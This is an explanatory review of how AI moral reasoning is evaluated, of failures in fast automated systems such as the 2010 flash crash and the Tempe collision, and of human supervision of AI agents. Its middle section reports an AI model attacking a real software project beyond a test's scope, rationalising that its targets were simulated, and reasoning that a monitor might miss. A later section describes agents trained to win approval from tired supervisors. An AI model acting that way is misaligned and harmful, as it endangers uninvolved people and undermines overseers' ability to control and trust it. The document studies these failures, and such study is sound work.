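Most tests of moral judgement tell the model which facts matter. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) warns that existing evaluations mainly check whether models match human judgements, which may not be enough to assess the reasoning models need in real use. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) also criticises prepackaged scenarios, and adds that researchers rarely test whether a model recognises when it needs more information.

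Kilov and colleagues score a model on how well it finds the morally relevant features of a case, weighs them, connects them to moral reasons, reaches a coherent judgement and notices what is missing. They compared six leading models with professional philosophers and people without special training. On standard scenarios, the models generally did better than the untrained people. When the researchers hid the relevant features among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse.

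An emergency call is much more like the second kind of case. The man who fell might talk about his stairs, his neighbour and his cat, and mention halfway through that he takes blood thinners. If the dispatcher misses this, it will send help too late, even though its values may be ordinary. An apparent content gap in its choices could then come from a failure to notice a fact. Kilov and colleagues' result also means that a high score on tidy dilemmas is weak evidence that a model will judge real calls well.

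Anyone who scores a model's moral reasoning has to decide what good moral reasoning is. Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) audit models' ethical reasoning for analytic quality, breadth, depth of explanation, consistency and decisiveness. An AI dispatcher that asks whether the man hit his head before it assigns a priority might do well on Kilov and colleagues' criterion of noticing missing information but lose marks for decisiveness. Both qualities are useful in an ambulance service, and a single score would not show which one the dispatcher lacked.

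Sample sizes can mislead too. Beautiful Minds' *What AI Gets Wrong When It Plays a Personality* describes a comparison of 404 people with 2,092 responses from two language models, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek. Each person is a separate judge, but the responses come from only two systems, so collecting more of them would measure those systems more precisely without showing how other models would answer.

In a paper in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities describe broader difficulties. One is what they call the facsimile problem, meaning that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. They also point out that moral decisions depend on many considerations that vary with context, and that people around the world disagree about morality. A model that matches American survey answers may therefore match little beyond American opinion. The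 researchers propose adversarial tests to look for failures and confirmatory tests to look for positive evidence of competence.

Haas and colleagues argue that it matters whether the machine dispatcher understands morality, even if it sends the right ambulances, because it may face cases that nobody has tested. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of them works, quotes their view that competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". A model that has memorised standard answers may fail on unusual cases, and a supervisor can't check every possible call in advance. A city could still decide that a long record of good dispatches is enough for routine calls, and ask for evidence of competence only where the machine handles unusual ones.

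### What models say and what they do

All these tests score a model's written answers to questions. AI agents also take actions, and an incident in July 2026 showed how much an agent's actions can differ from its answers.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing how well AI models could hack into simulated networks. According to its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), some models took unsanctioned actions against real people uninvolved in the test. In the most serious case, Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, tried to get malicious code into a real software project. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. Internet access was on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards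 against hacking were off.

Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that the people it was targeting were simulated characters in the exercise. If this was a sincere mistake, the model lacked knowledge, and better information should have corrected its conduct. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the situation in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the test. Then they either let the model continue its task or questioned it about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

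After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. But after 16 edits, it still attacked in every observed run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only three of 25 runs. The explicit prohibition therefore changed its conduct far more than facts from which it could have inferred the prohibition, although three failures in 25 would be too many for a rule that protects real people.

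Six of the seven models in this comparison, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence in only three models that conduct didn't match answers.

One explanation is that the models have the right standard available but don't apply it during a long task. The records give this some support, since only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs with an attack, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm. A direct question raises the moral issue, while a difficult technical task may never do so. If so, someone who asks the ambulance dispatcher about fairness may learn nothing about how it handles a busy night.

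In the reasoning it did produce, Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file written for AI coding assistants, although human programmers who use such assistants have these files too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If these were careless mistakes, some would presumably have supported the opposite conclusion. The researchers see this as evidence of "motivated reasoning", in which a model reasons its way to the conclusion that its plan is acceptable.

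This makes it harder to separate the knowledge gap from the content gap. A reader of such reasoning sees a machine with ordinary values and a false belief, but the belief may be there only because it permits the action. Järviniemi and colleagues note that an automatic monitor at Anthropic would probably have missed similar behaviour by Mythos 5 in another incident, because the faulty reasoning made the actions look justified. The dispatcher could likewise write that a caller "is probably not badly hurt" whenever sending an ambulance is inconvenient. A supervisor could detect this by comparing many such statements with the patients' later condition. If the errors were honest, the dispatcher should also have overestimated how badly some callers were hurt.

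The experiments used hacking tasks, so they can't show how often the same thing would happen in an ambulance service. Some models also seem to notice that they are being tested, which may make them behave better. People act against their stated principles too, and find convenient reasons for it, but the researchers didn't give people a comparable task, so the results don't show that the gap between principles and actions is wider in machines.

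### Outcomes and intentions

People might judge the machine dispatcher differently from a good human one even if both weighed every call in the same way. César Hidalgo and colleagues concluded from more than 80 randomised experiments that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and other people more by intentions.

Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, examined this with 625 participants from the United Kingdom. They read about incidents involving "Alice", who gives women smaller pay rises, for instance, or injures a pedestrian while swerving to avoid a tree. Some participants read that Alice was a person and others that she was a machine. Everyone rated how harmful, how intentional and how wrong each action was. With harm H and intention I on a scale from 0 to 1, these equations fit the ratings of wrongness W best:

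person: W = 0.161 + 0.204H + 0.372I + 0.226HI

machine: W = 0.199 + 0.334H + 0.216I + 0.158HI

The last term in each equation lets harm count for more when it is intentional. Two invented cases illustrate the difference. In one, a dispatcher makes an honest mistake and a patient suffers badly. In the other, a dispatcher deliberately makes a caller wait, but the caller turns out to be fine.

| Case | Harm | Intention | Wrongness if a person did it | Wrongness if a machine did it |
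|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake, bad result | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Deliberate delay, mild result | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

The equations predict that people will excuse the human dispatcher's mistake more readily than the machine's, but judge her more harshly than the machine for the deliberate delay. If supervisors care mostly about a machine's results, they may be slow to investigate one that treats some callers unfairly as long as those callers recover.

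Harm and intention explained about half the variation in judgements of the human Alice but only 27 per cent for the machine. Either something else affected how people judged machines, or people disagreed more about them. It is also unclear what participants meant when they rated a machine's action as intentional.

Zhang and colleagues also varied how they described the machine. When they described it as able to plan and act, participants judged it more as they judged a person, giving more weight to intention and less to harm. Describing it as able to feel did not have this effect. Because an AI agent visibly plans, people may judge it more like a colleague than they would a simple dispatch program.

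### The robot and its engineers

Reminding people that somebody designed the machine can also change their judgements. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) asked 1,002 American adults about a runaway mine train carrying four miners. Diverting it onto a side rail would save them but kill another miner. Each participant judged one of four agents.

| Whom participants judged | Diverting is permissible | Diverting should happen |
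|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A repair robot "programmed by the company's engineers" | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the repairman and the robot similarly when the robot's engineers were not mentioned. Mentioning the engineers lowered approval of the robot by about ten percentage points, although every robot has designers and the act was identical. People also judged the engineers more strictly than the robot described without them, most clearly on whether the diversion should happen. The differences from the repairman were less certain.

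Chen and Xie suggest that programming a robot turns a tragic exception into a standing rule, which people may resist even if they would accept the same act once. Alternatively, mentioning programming may remind people that a company has delegated a life-and-death decision to a machine. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Participants also weren't told whether the engineers wrote explicit rules or trained the robot on data, and people might hold engineers less responsible for what a system learned.

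A city that sets Γ is in the same position as the engineers. Residents who would forgive a dispatcher for holding back one ambulance might object to a published formula under which one is held back every night. Officials who follow people's ordinary standards therefore have to decide whether to use those people apply to a dispatcher, a machine or a designer of machines.

The wording of the question also affects the answers. More than a quarter of the participants who called the diversion impermissible still said it should happen. A supervisor might likewise think a dispatch was right but refuse to mark it "acceptable".

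Trolley-style cases may also be a poor guide to what people expect of an AI ambulance dispatcher. Malle and colleagues' later experiments, as Chen and Xie report them, found that people hold humans and robots to similar norms in such dilemmas but blame humans less than robots for doing nothing. Kneer and Viehoff (2025) found a difference in norms when resources are scarce, with people more often wanting an AI than a human to choose fairness over the greatest total benefit. An ambulance service distributes a scarce resource, so residents may expect an AI dispatcher to give more weight to equal treatment than they would expect of a human, even if it saves fewer lives.

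### Resistance to machines that make moral decisions

Some people object to a machine making the decision, whatever it decides. Bigman and Gray (2018) found this aversion in decisions about driving, law, medicine and war, and it persisted even when the machine's decisions turned out well. They linked it to the belief that machines cannot fully think or feel. When participants in Chen and Xie's experiment explained their answers in their own words, 6 to 12 per cent of those in the three robot groups mainly objected that a robot isn't a moral agent.

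People can rate a machine as less moral than a human without judging its act more harshly. In *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, participants gave an AI an average morality score of 53 and a human 62 for the same choice, but their ratings of how permissible and how wrong the choice was did not differ significantly. Whether people seem to judge machines more strictly can therefore depend on whether they are asked about the agent or the act.

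Attitudes to artificial moral advisers are just as hard to interpret. The participants who preferred GPT-4's moral explanations in Aharoni and colleagues' experiment were fairly unwilling to ask a chatbot for moral advice, averaging 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. They also thought it rather unlikely that a computer would ever surpass people in moral intelligence. Few of them used chatbots much at the time, so their answers may be a poor guide to the attitudes of people who now consult one every day.

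Presentation may also matter. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* draws on research suggesting that emotional expressions, personal views and displays of confidence make a language model seem more human, particularly when it gives moral advice. A company could add all of these to the dispatcher's explanations without changing any of its decisions. The city could test how much they sway a supervisor by showing her the same decisions with and without them and comparing how many she overrules.

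## Fast automated systems in markets, on roads and in war

Stock markets, cars and air defences used fast automated systems long before AI agents existed, and investigators have reconstructed some of their failures to the second. Most of these systems had simple, written aims, such as selling a set number of contracts or driving along a route. This keeps the content gap small and makes it easier to see how much harm speed does by itself.

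### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated the crash together. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of their findings.

An investment company wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time. This time it used a program set to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

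| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | The program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-Mini falls about 3 per cent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | It falls another 1.7 per cent |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| About 2:51 | The program finishes selling |
| About 3:00 | Most individual shares are back at normal prices |

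The rule had a flaw that anyone could have found beforehand. It counted every trade as volume, even when high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were passing the same contracts back and forth. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program's sales target for the next would be 1,800. If the traders then passed the contracts around twice as often, the target would rise to 3,600, although there were no new buyers.

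People had about 13 minutes between the start of the selling and the lowest price. *Quantifying instabilities risks in subsecond algorithmic trading*, a paper that the UK government hosts, argues that a human with a big enough stop button could in principle have halted a crash this slow. But traders who saw prices fall didn't know why. Some suspected faulty data, and others feared a catastrophe they hadn't heard about yet. Like the supervisor in Wiener's argument, they couldn't have known when to press such a button.

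The five-second pause was too short for anyone to work out the cause. According to the regulators, selling pressure eased during the pause and more buyers appeared. The recovery started straight afterwards, which suggests but doesn't prove that the pause caused it. The program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, so it sold more than half of the total around or after the low point, much of it while prices were rising. The market evidently recovered without anybody stopping the seller.

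After other pauses, people's decisions made the crisis worse, even though they had at least a little time to think. Many firms' trading systems had stopped automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could assess the situation. A significant number of firms then withdrew from the market. That was sensible for each firm, but together the withdrawals left almost nobody to buy certain shares, and some trades went through at a penny a share or at $100,000.

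After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from their earlier level. The remedy was incomplete, since someone who had sold at half the normal price was still bound by the sale. An ambulance service has no similar remedy, because it can't undo an eight-minute wait.

Explaining the crash took far longer than the crash itself. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, the joint findings were released on 30 September, nearly five months later, and they did not settle the matter. The data company Nanex blamed floods of price quotes and delays in the data feeds, and argued that the big sell program had not pushed the price down. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, used records of individual E-Mini trades and found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern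 when prices fell. If so, their programs did harm in these conditions while working as usual, and a supervisor watching for a malfunction would not have found one.

The authorities eventually punished a British trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, for spoofing, which means misleading others with orders the trader intends to cancel. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), he admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance of orders on the day of the crash, and a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that he got a year of home detention after prosecutors praised his help in catching others. Sarao was answerable for deceiving people, but it is much less clear who should answer for a collapse that came largely from many programs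 each doing what its owner intended.

### Crashes that last less than a second

Some price movements are over before anybody can notice them. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden crashes and spikes. To count as a crash, a price had to fall at least ten times before rising and lose more than 0.8 per cent (40 cents on a $50 share) in under 1.5 seconds. A spike was the equivalent upward movement. They found 18,520 events, which Laly (2019), in *HFTs and Flash Events*, calculates as about 15 per trading day.

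Johnson and colleagues compare these durations with human limits. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, and in many activities people need at least a second to notice a signal and physically react. They found that the distribution of event sizes changed near these limits. The sizes of events lasting over a second followed a power law, in which doubling the size divides the frequency by a fixed factor. This pattern broke down as they included shorter and shorter events, beginning at about 650 milliseconds for crashes.

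They interpret this as a shift from a market of people and machines to an "all-machine phase", and offer a model of how it could happen. Each of N traders looks at the last m price movements, recorded simply as up or down, and chooses between strategies for responding to them. The number of different strategies is 2^(m+1), so the ratio of strategies to traders is

η = 2^(m+1) / N

Suppose a market has 160 traders. If they look at nine past movements, 1,024 strategies exist, η is 6.4, and two traders will seldom use the same strategy. If they look at only three, 16 strategies exist, η is 0.1, and an average of ten traders share each strategy. They then buy or sell together without meaning to, and the price jumps. Johnson and colleagues associate the crowded case with very short times, because a program that must act in milliseconds has to be simple and can't consult much history. Price swings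 grow in proportion to the number of traders in the crowded market, but only to its square root in the diverse one, so four times as many traders would make the swings four times as large in the first and twice as large in the second.

The model produces crashes like the real ones, but other mechanisms could too, and Johnson and colleagues invite other explanations. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, propose a much more ordinary one. They examined 5,140 events from four volatile months and traced about 68 per cent to intermarket sweep orders. A trader who uses such an order must also send orders to the other exchanges to trade at the best prices displayed there. The rest of the order can then work through one exchange's offers at worse and worse prices, even if other exchanges have better offers further down their lists. US rules allowed this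 because they protected only the best price at each exchange.

In one of their examples, from October 2008, the price of Goldman Sachs shares fell by $1.89 in under 400 milliseconds and then returned to its previous level. The fall consisted of 58 trades, and the last 57 were marked as sweep orders. Ten or more falls in a row may come from a single decision to sell a lot of shares at once, even though they look like the result of ten or more decisions.

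Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, reached a similar conclusion from 5,529 events in 2007 and 2008. In about 60 per cent of them, a single order moved the price by at least 0.5 per cent. In 40 per cent of the crashes and 45 per cent of the spikes, one order alone moved the price past the 0.8 per cent threshold. A person could have placed such an order. Their data recorded times only to the nearest second, which makes the sequence within each event less certain.

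Johnson and colleagues argued that no peculiar rule about falling prices could be responsible, because spikes were as common as crashes. Golub's explanation is consistent with this, since a large buy order can use up the available offers just as a large sell order can use up the bids. A substantial minority of events might still come from programs reacting to one another, but the evidence for a separate all-machine phase is weak.

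The dispute over what starts these crashes matters for prevention, but it makes little difference to oversight in real time because nobody can interrupt a 400-millisecond crash. In Gizmodo's *A new digital world is emerging that's too fast for us*, Johnson says humans become "inert and ineffective" at these speeds. Regulators may have to make trading slower or more varied if programs are crowding into the same strategies, but they could change one rule if sweep orders are to blame. According to *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash*, about a dozen such events were still happening each day in 2017, and many people in the market had stopped tracking them.

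### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a mistake in installing software. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician failed to install new code on one of the eight servers that sent customers' orders to the market. That server still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had originally stopped the function when an order was complete, but Knight moved the counter in 2005 without testing the function afterwards.

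When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began filling orders but did not detect when they had been filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to four million trades, an average of nearly 1,500 a second.

Knight had received a warning. From 8:01 that morning, its systems sent staff 97 emails with an error message that named the old function. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account, but the account collected trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the trades came from. Their monitoring screen didn't show the account's $2 million limit, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

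Knight's technicians then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, because they believed it was at fault. This activated the old function on those servers too. In the delayed-feedback model, a supervisor who knows what is wrong can still overcorrect because her figures are old. But Knight's technicians had misunderstood the fault, and more recent figures on the size of the position wouldn't have corrected that.

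Staff could have limited the loss by disconnecting the system from the market, even without understanding the cause. Knight had no procedure that told them when to do so, and no automatic limit that would have done it. The firm lost about $10 million a minute on average while staff looked for the cause. If the losses had built up evenly, stopping after five minutes would have saved roughly $400 million.

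Speed turned a small mistake into a disaster at Knight. A clerk repeating an order by hand every ten seconds would have made 270 unwanted trades in 45 minutes, and a colleague would probably have asked what he was doing. But staff also had 45 minutes to switch the system off. The SEC held the firm responsible for its missing safeguards, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) adds that the losses had brought the company close to bankruptcy.

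### The collision in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB, the US transport safety board, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's records and an in-car video.

| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What the operator did |
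|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other", and predicted no collision | Still looked down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Still looked down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer round her | Still looked down |
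| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second, without an alert | Looked up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to slow down gently | Watched the road |
| 0.02 | Handed over control | Turned the wheel |

The car hit her at 39 miles an hour. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software had tracked the woman for more than five seconds without predicting where she was going. Whenever it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movement and treated her as something that had only just appeared. It could recognise pedestrians, but it never classified her as one.

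Engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for nothing. The delay gave the software time to check the danger and the operator a chance to take over, but the operator got no signal that it had begun. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether, not merely to soften the impact.

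A rough calculation suggests that without that design, the car would have reached her at about 18 miles an hour instead of 39. This assumes that it braked at its permitted maximum of 7 metres per second squared from the moment it recognised the emergency. Real brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the actual speed would be somewhat higher, but she would also have had slightly longer to get out of the way.

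The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 243 feet away. A driver who noticed the woman then, reacted in 1.5 seconds and braked at the same rate would have stopped in about 190 feet. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and had looked away from the road for long periods throughout the trip.

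The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber. The company had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking, cut the crew from two operators to one, and rarely checked the videos that would have shown operators not watching the road. Long periods without incident make people less attentive when they monitor automation, and the NTSB found that Uber had done too little about this. It also listed the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak supervision of testing as contributing factors. Only the operator faced criminal charges. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

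The morally important choices in the Tempe case were how many false alarms to accept, whether to brake when a collision was unavoidable, and whether one person could supervise the car alone. People made those choices in offices, with plenty of time to argue about them. The software didn't register that a person was there, and it never compared one person's life with another's. The record contains nothing like the choice often imagined in discussions of driverless cars, where the car must decide in an instant whom to kill, as in the trolley problem.

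In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car braked and struck her, then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over after a crash is normally sensible, but the car's designers had to decide in advance how low the probability of someone being underneath had to be before the car moved.

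These two cases can't rule out that a car will face a real choice between victims. A car that swerves shifts risk from some people to others, and designers have to decide how much risk each may bear. But they decide this mostly through general settings, as a city does when it chooses the value of Γ, so an evaluator can examine the choice long before an emergency.

### Patriot missiles and target lists

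The Patriot is a US air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them, and can fire automatically or with its crew's approval. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two aircraft from their own side, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait on 23 March. The Patriot classified it as a missile that homes in on radar stations. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had no reply from the aircraft's identification equipment, which had probably failed, and their battery lacked communications equipment that would have given them a fuller picture of the airspace. The rule for recognising such missiles was also too broad, because it covered types from around the world instead of only those Iraq was likely to have.

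The inquiry found that crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It also concluded that if this crew had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. The minute they had might have been enough if they had been trained in how to use it.

Ten days later a Patriot shot down a US Navy jet and killed its pilot. The US Defense Science Board, which reviewed the Patriot's performance, pointed out that the system's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, there were few enemy missiles and many friendly flights. In a hypothetical case with ten enemy missiles and 40,000 friendly flights, a system that identifies every missile and 99.99 per cent of the friendly flights correctly will produce ten real alarms and four false ones. A crew that trusts every alarm will then be wrong more than a quarter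 of the time.

In more recent wars, the dispute has been about how long people spend checking targets that software suggests. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Some officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man. They also said the army knew about one identification in ten was wrong. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine every target independently.

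If the officers' account is accurate, reviewers decided in 20 seconds because of the number of names and the pace that commanders wanted, not because of the machine's speed. A name on a list can usually wait, unlike the missile that appeared to be coming towards the Patriot crew. A hundred reviewers, each spending a full working day per name, could have finished the whole list in 370 working days. But doubling the time spent checking that a target was a man would hardly have helped, because that check can't reveal that he is the wrong man.

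### Would slower machines have done less harm?

| Event | Time people had | What else went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Crash lasting under a second | None that they could use | In many cases, a rule that protected only the best price |
| Crash of May 2010 | About 13 minutes before the low | A sell program that ignored price, and uncertainty about the cause |
| Knight Capital | 89 minutes of unread warnings, then 45 minutes | An unchecked installation and no rule for disconnecting |
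| Tempe | 5.6 seconds after detection | A distracted operator, a late alert and discarded tracking data |
| The Tornado | About a minute | A broad classification rule, missing communications and training to trust the system |

Speed alone ruled out human intervention only in the first case, and even there a different rule about orders might have prevented many of the crashes. The last 15 seconds of the fall in May 2010 were perhaps also too fast for people, since an automatic pause could act in that time but a committee couldn't. In the other cases people had some time, but lacked the information, the instructions or the attention to use it. Speed still mattered, because it determined how much damage each wasted minute did at Knight and how short a lapse in the operator's attention could lead to a crash in Tempe.

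These cases are few and biased. Investigators write long reports about disasters but seldom about the times when somebody stopped a fast machine before it did harm, so the cases can't show how often people succeed. Investigators also look for faults that somebody can correct or be fined for, so they will nearly always find a missing procedure, and may underestimate how hard it would have been to follow one under pressure.

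These cases also don't show whether building in delay is generally safer. If the Patriot had waited, the Tornado's crew would probably have survived, because the aircraft's changing flight path would soon have distinguished it from a missile. In Tempe the software did wait, and the car travelled about 60 feet closer to the woman before the operator heard anything.

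## People supervising AI agents

The operator in Tempe was supervising a car that seldom needed her, and she stopped watching it. People who supervise AI agents are in a similar position, because the agent works through a long task, occasionally asks permission, and is usually right. Most measurements of how well people supervise agents come from programming, where every request and answer leaves a record.

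### The irony of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). In Naito's summary, automation leaves people with the work that suits them least, which is monitoring a system that usually works and stepping in when it fails in an unfamiliar way. The more reliable the system is, the less practice they get and the less prepared they are for a failure.

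*Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) gives the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people, as an example. The autopilot suddenly disengaged, and pilots with too little practice at flying by hand made the wrong decisions. An ambulance supervisor could lose practice in the same way. If an AI system has made every dispatch decision for three years, she may no longer know which calls sound minor but turn out to be serious, and she will need that knowledge when the system fails.

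People also tend to overlook problems that a machine doesn't point out. This is one form of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automatic system instead of checking for oneself. The article describes a 1999 flight-simulation experiment in which Skitka and colleagues gave some participants an aid that occasionally failed to warn them. Those participants missed 41 per cent of problems, while participants without an aid missed 3 per cent. The task was manageable without the aid, so those who were given it had apparently stopped looking for themselves.

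### Does overseeing weaken the overseer?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's irony to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them, so its supervisor takes shortcuts, such as trusting text because it is fluent. She also does less of the work herself, so she gradually loses the skill she needs to review it.

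Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make this worse. Suppose a company treats each approval as a sign of success and trains its agent to get more of them. A tired supervisor approves confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, so the agent learns to produce these, which makes careful review even less likely. Mitchell and colleagues don't show that this has happened.

The studies that Mitchell and colleagues cite support parts of their argument. In one, experienced programmers who supervised agents assumed that an agent would do what its plan described, and that code was correct if it passed its automatic tests. This is good evidence that the programmers took shortcuts, but it doesn't show that they had been more careful before. Another study found weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model. Mitchell and colleagues call this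 initial evidence, and the study tested writing rather than supervision. They also quote programmers who find the work stultifying. A stronger test would measure how many errors the same supervisors catch before and after several months of overseeing agents.

They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as a long plan unfolds. This difference is a good reason to think that agents are harder to supervise, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it.

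### How people answer permission requests

Claude Code is Anthropic's AI agent for programming. Originally, it asked the user by default before running a command or changing a file. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests. By August the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced that an automatic check would replace most of the requests.

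Users who approve almost every command may still be checking carefully. If 2 commands in 100 are bad, a perfect reviewer will approve the other 98. To find out whether users are checking, someone has to insert a bad command and see whether they approve it.

Anthropic tested how people supervise AI agents with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one routine request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent among testers who saw the command early in a session and about 5 per cent among those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

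Anthropic attributes such results to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Fatigue could explain the fall from 17 to 5 per cent, but it can't easily explain why about 83 per cent of testers approved the command early in the session. Perhaps they were already in the habit of clicking "approve", or didn't recognise the danger. They were working in a test environment, so they had no files of their own to lose, but they knew that somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it was presenting the automatic check as a safer replacement, but the experiment is still much better evidence than the approval rate.

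Many users had already stopped reviewing individual commands. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a permission request, and nearly all of them had rules broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission requests switched off.

Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presented for whole tasks, compared with 3 per cent of single requests. A plan explains what the agent intends to do before the work starts, whereas a request to run one command interrupts the user and often gives little idea of what the command is for. Users probably rejected some plans because they wanted something else, not because they saw a danger, but they had at least read enough of the plan to disagree with it.

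### How supervision changes with experience

In February 2026 Anthropic published figures on how people's supervision of Claude Code changes with experience, and CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reproduces the main findings. New users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions. According to jc-aiwiki's summary, this rises to more than 40 per cent among users with at least 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with about 5 per cent among people with ten sessions.

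Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users stop checking each action and intervene when they think it necessary. That would be a sensible way to supervise, and it counts against the idea that experience simply makes people passive. However, users who approve every step can say no when the agent asks, so they have less need to interrupt. This may partly explain why experienced users interrupt more often. Their higher rate also doesn't show whether they interrupted the right actions.

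Interrupting an agent also takes constant attention. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so a user who looks away for a minute will often miss the whole turn. By January 2026 the longest turns had grown to more than 45 minutes, and probably few people watched one in full.

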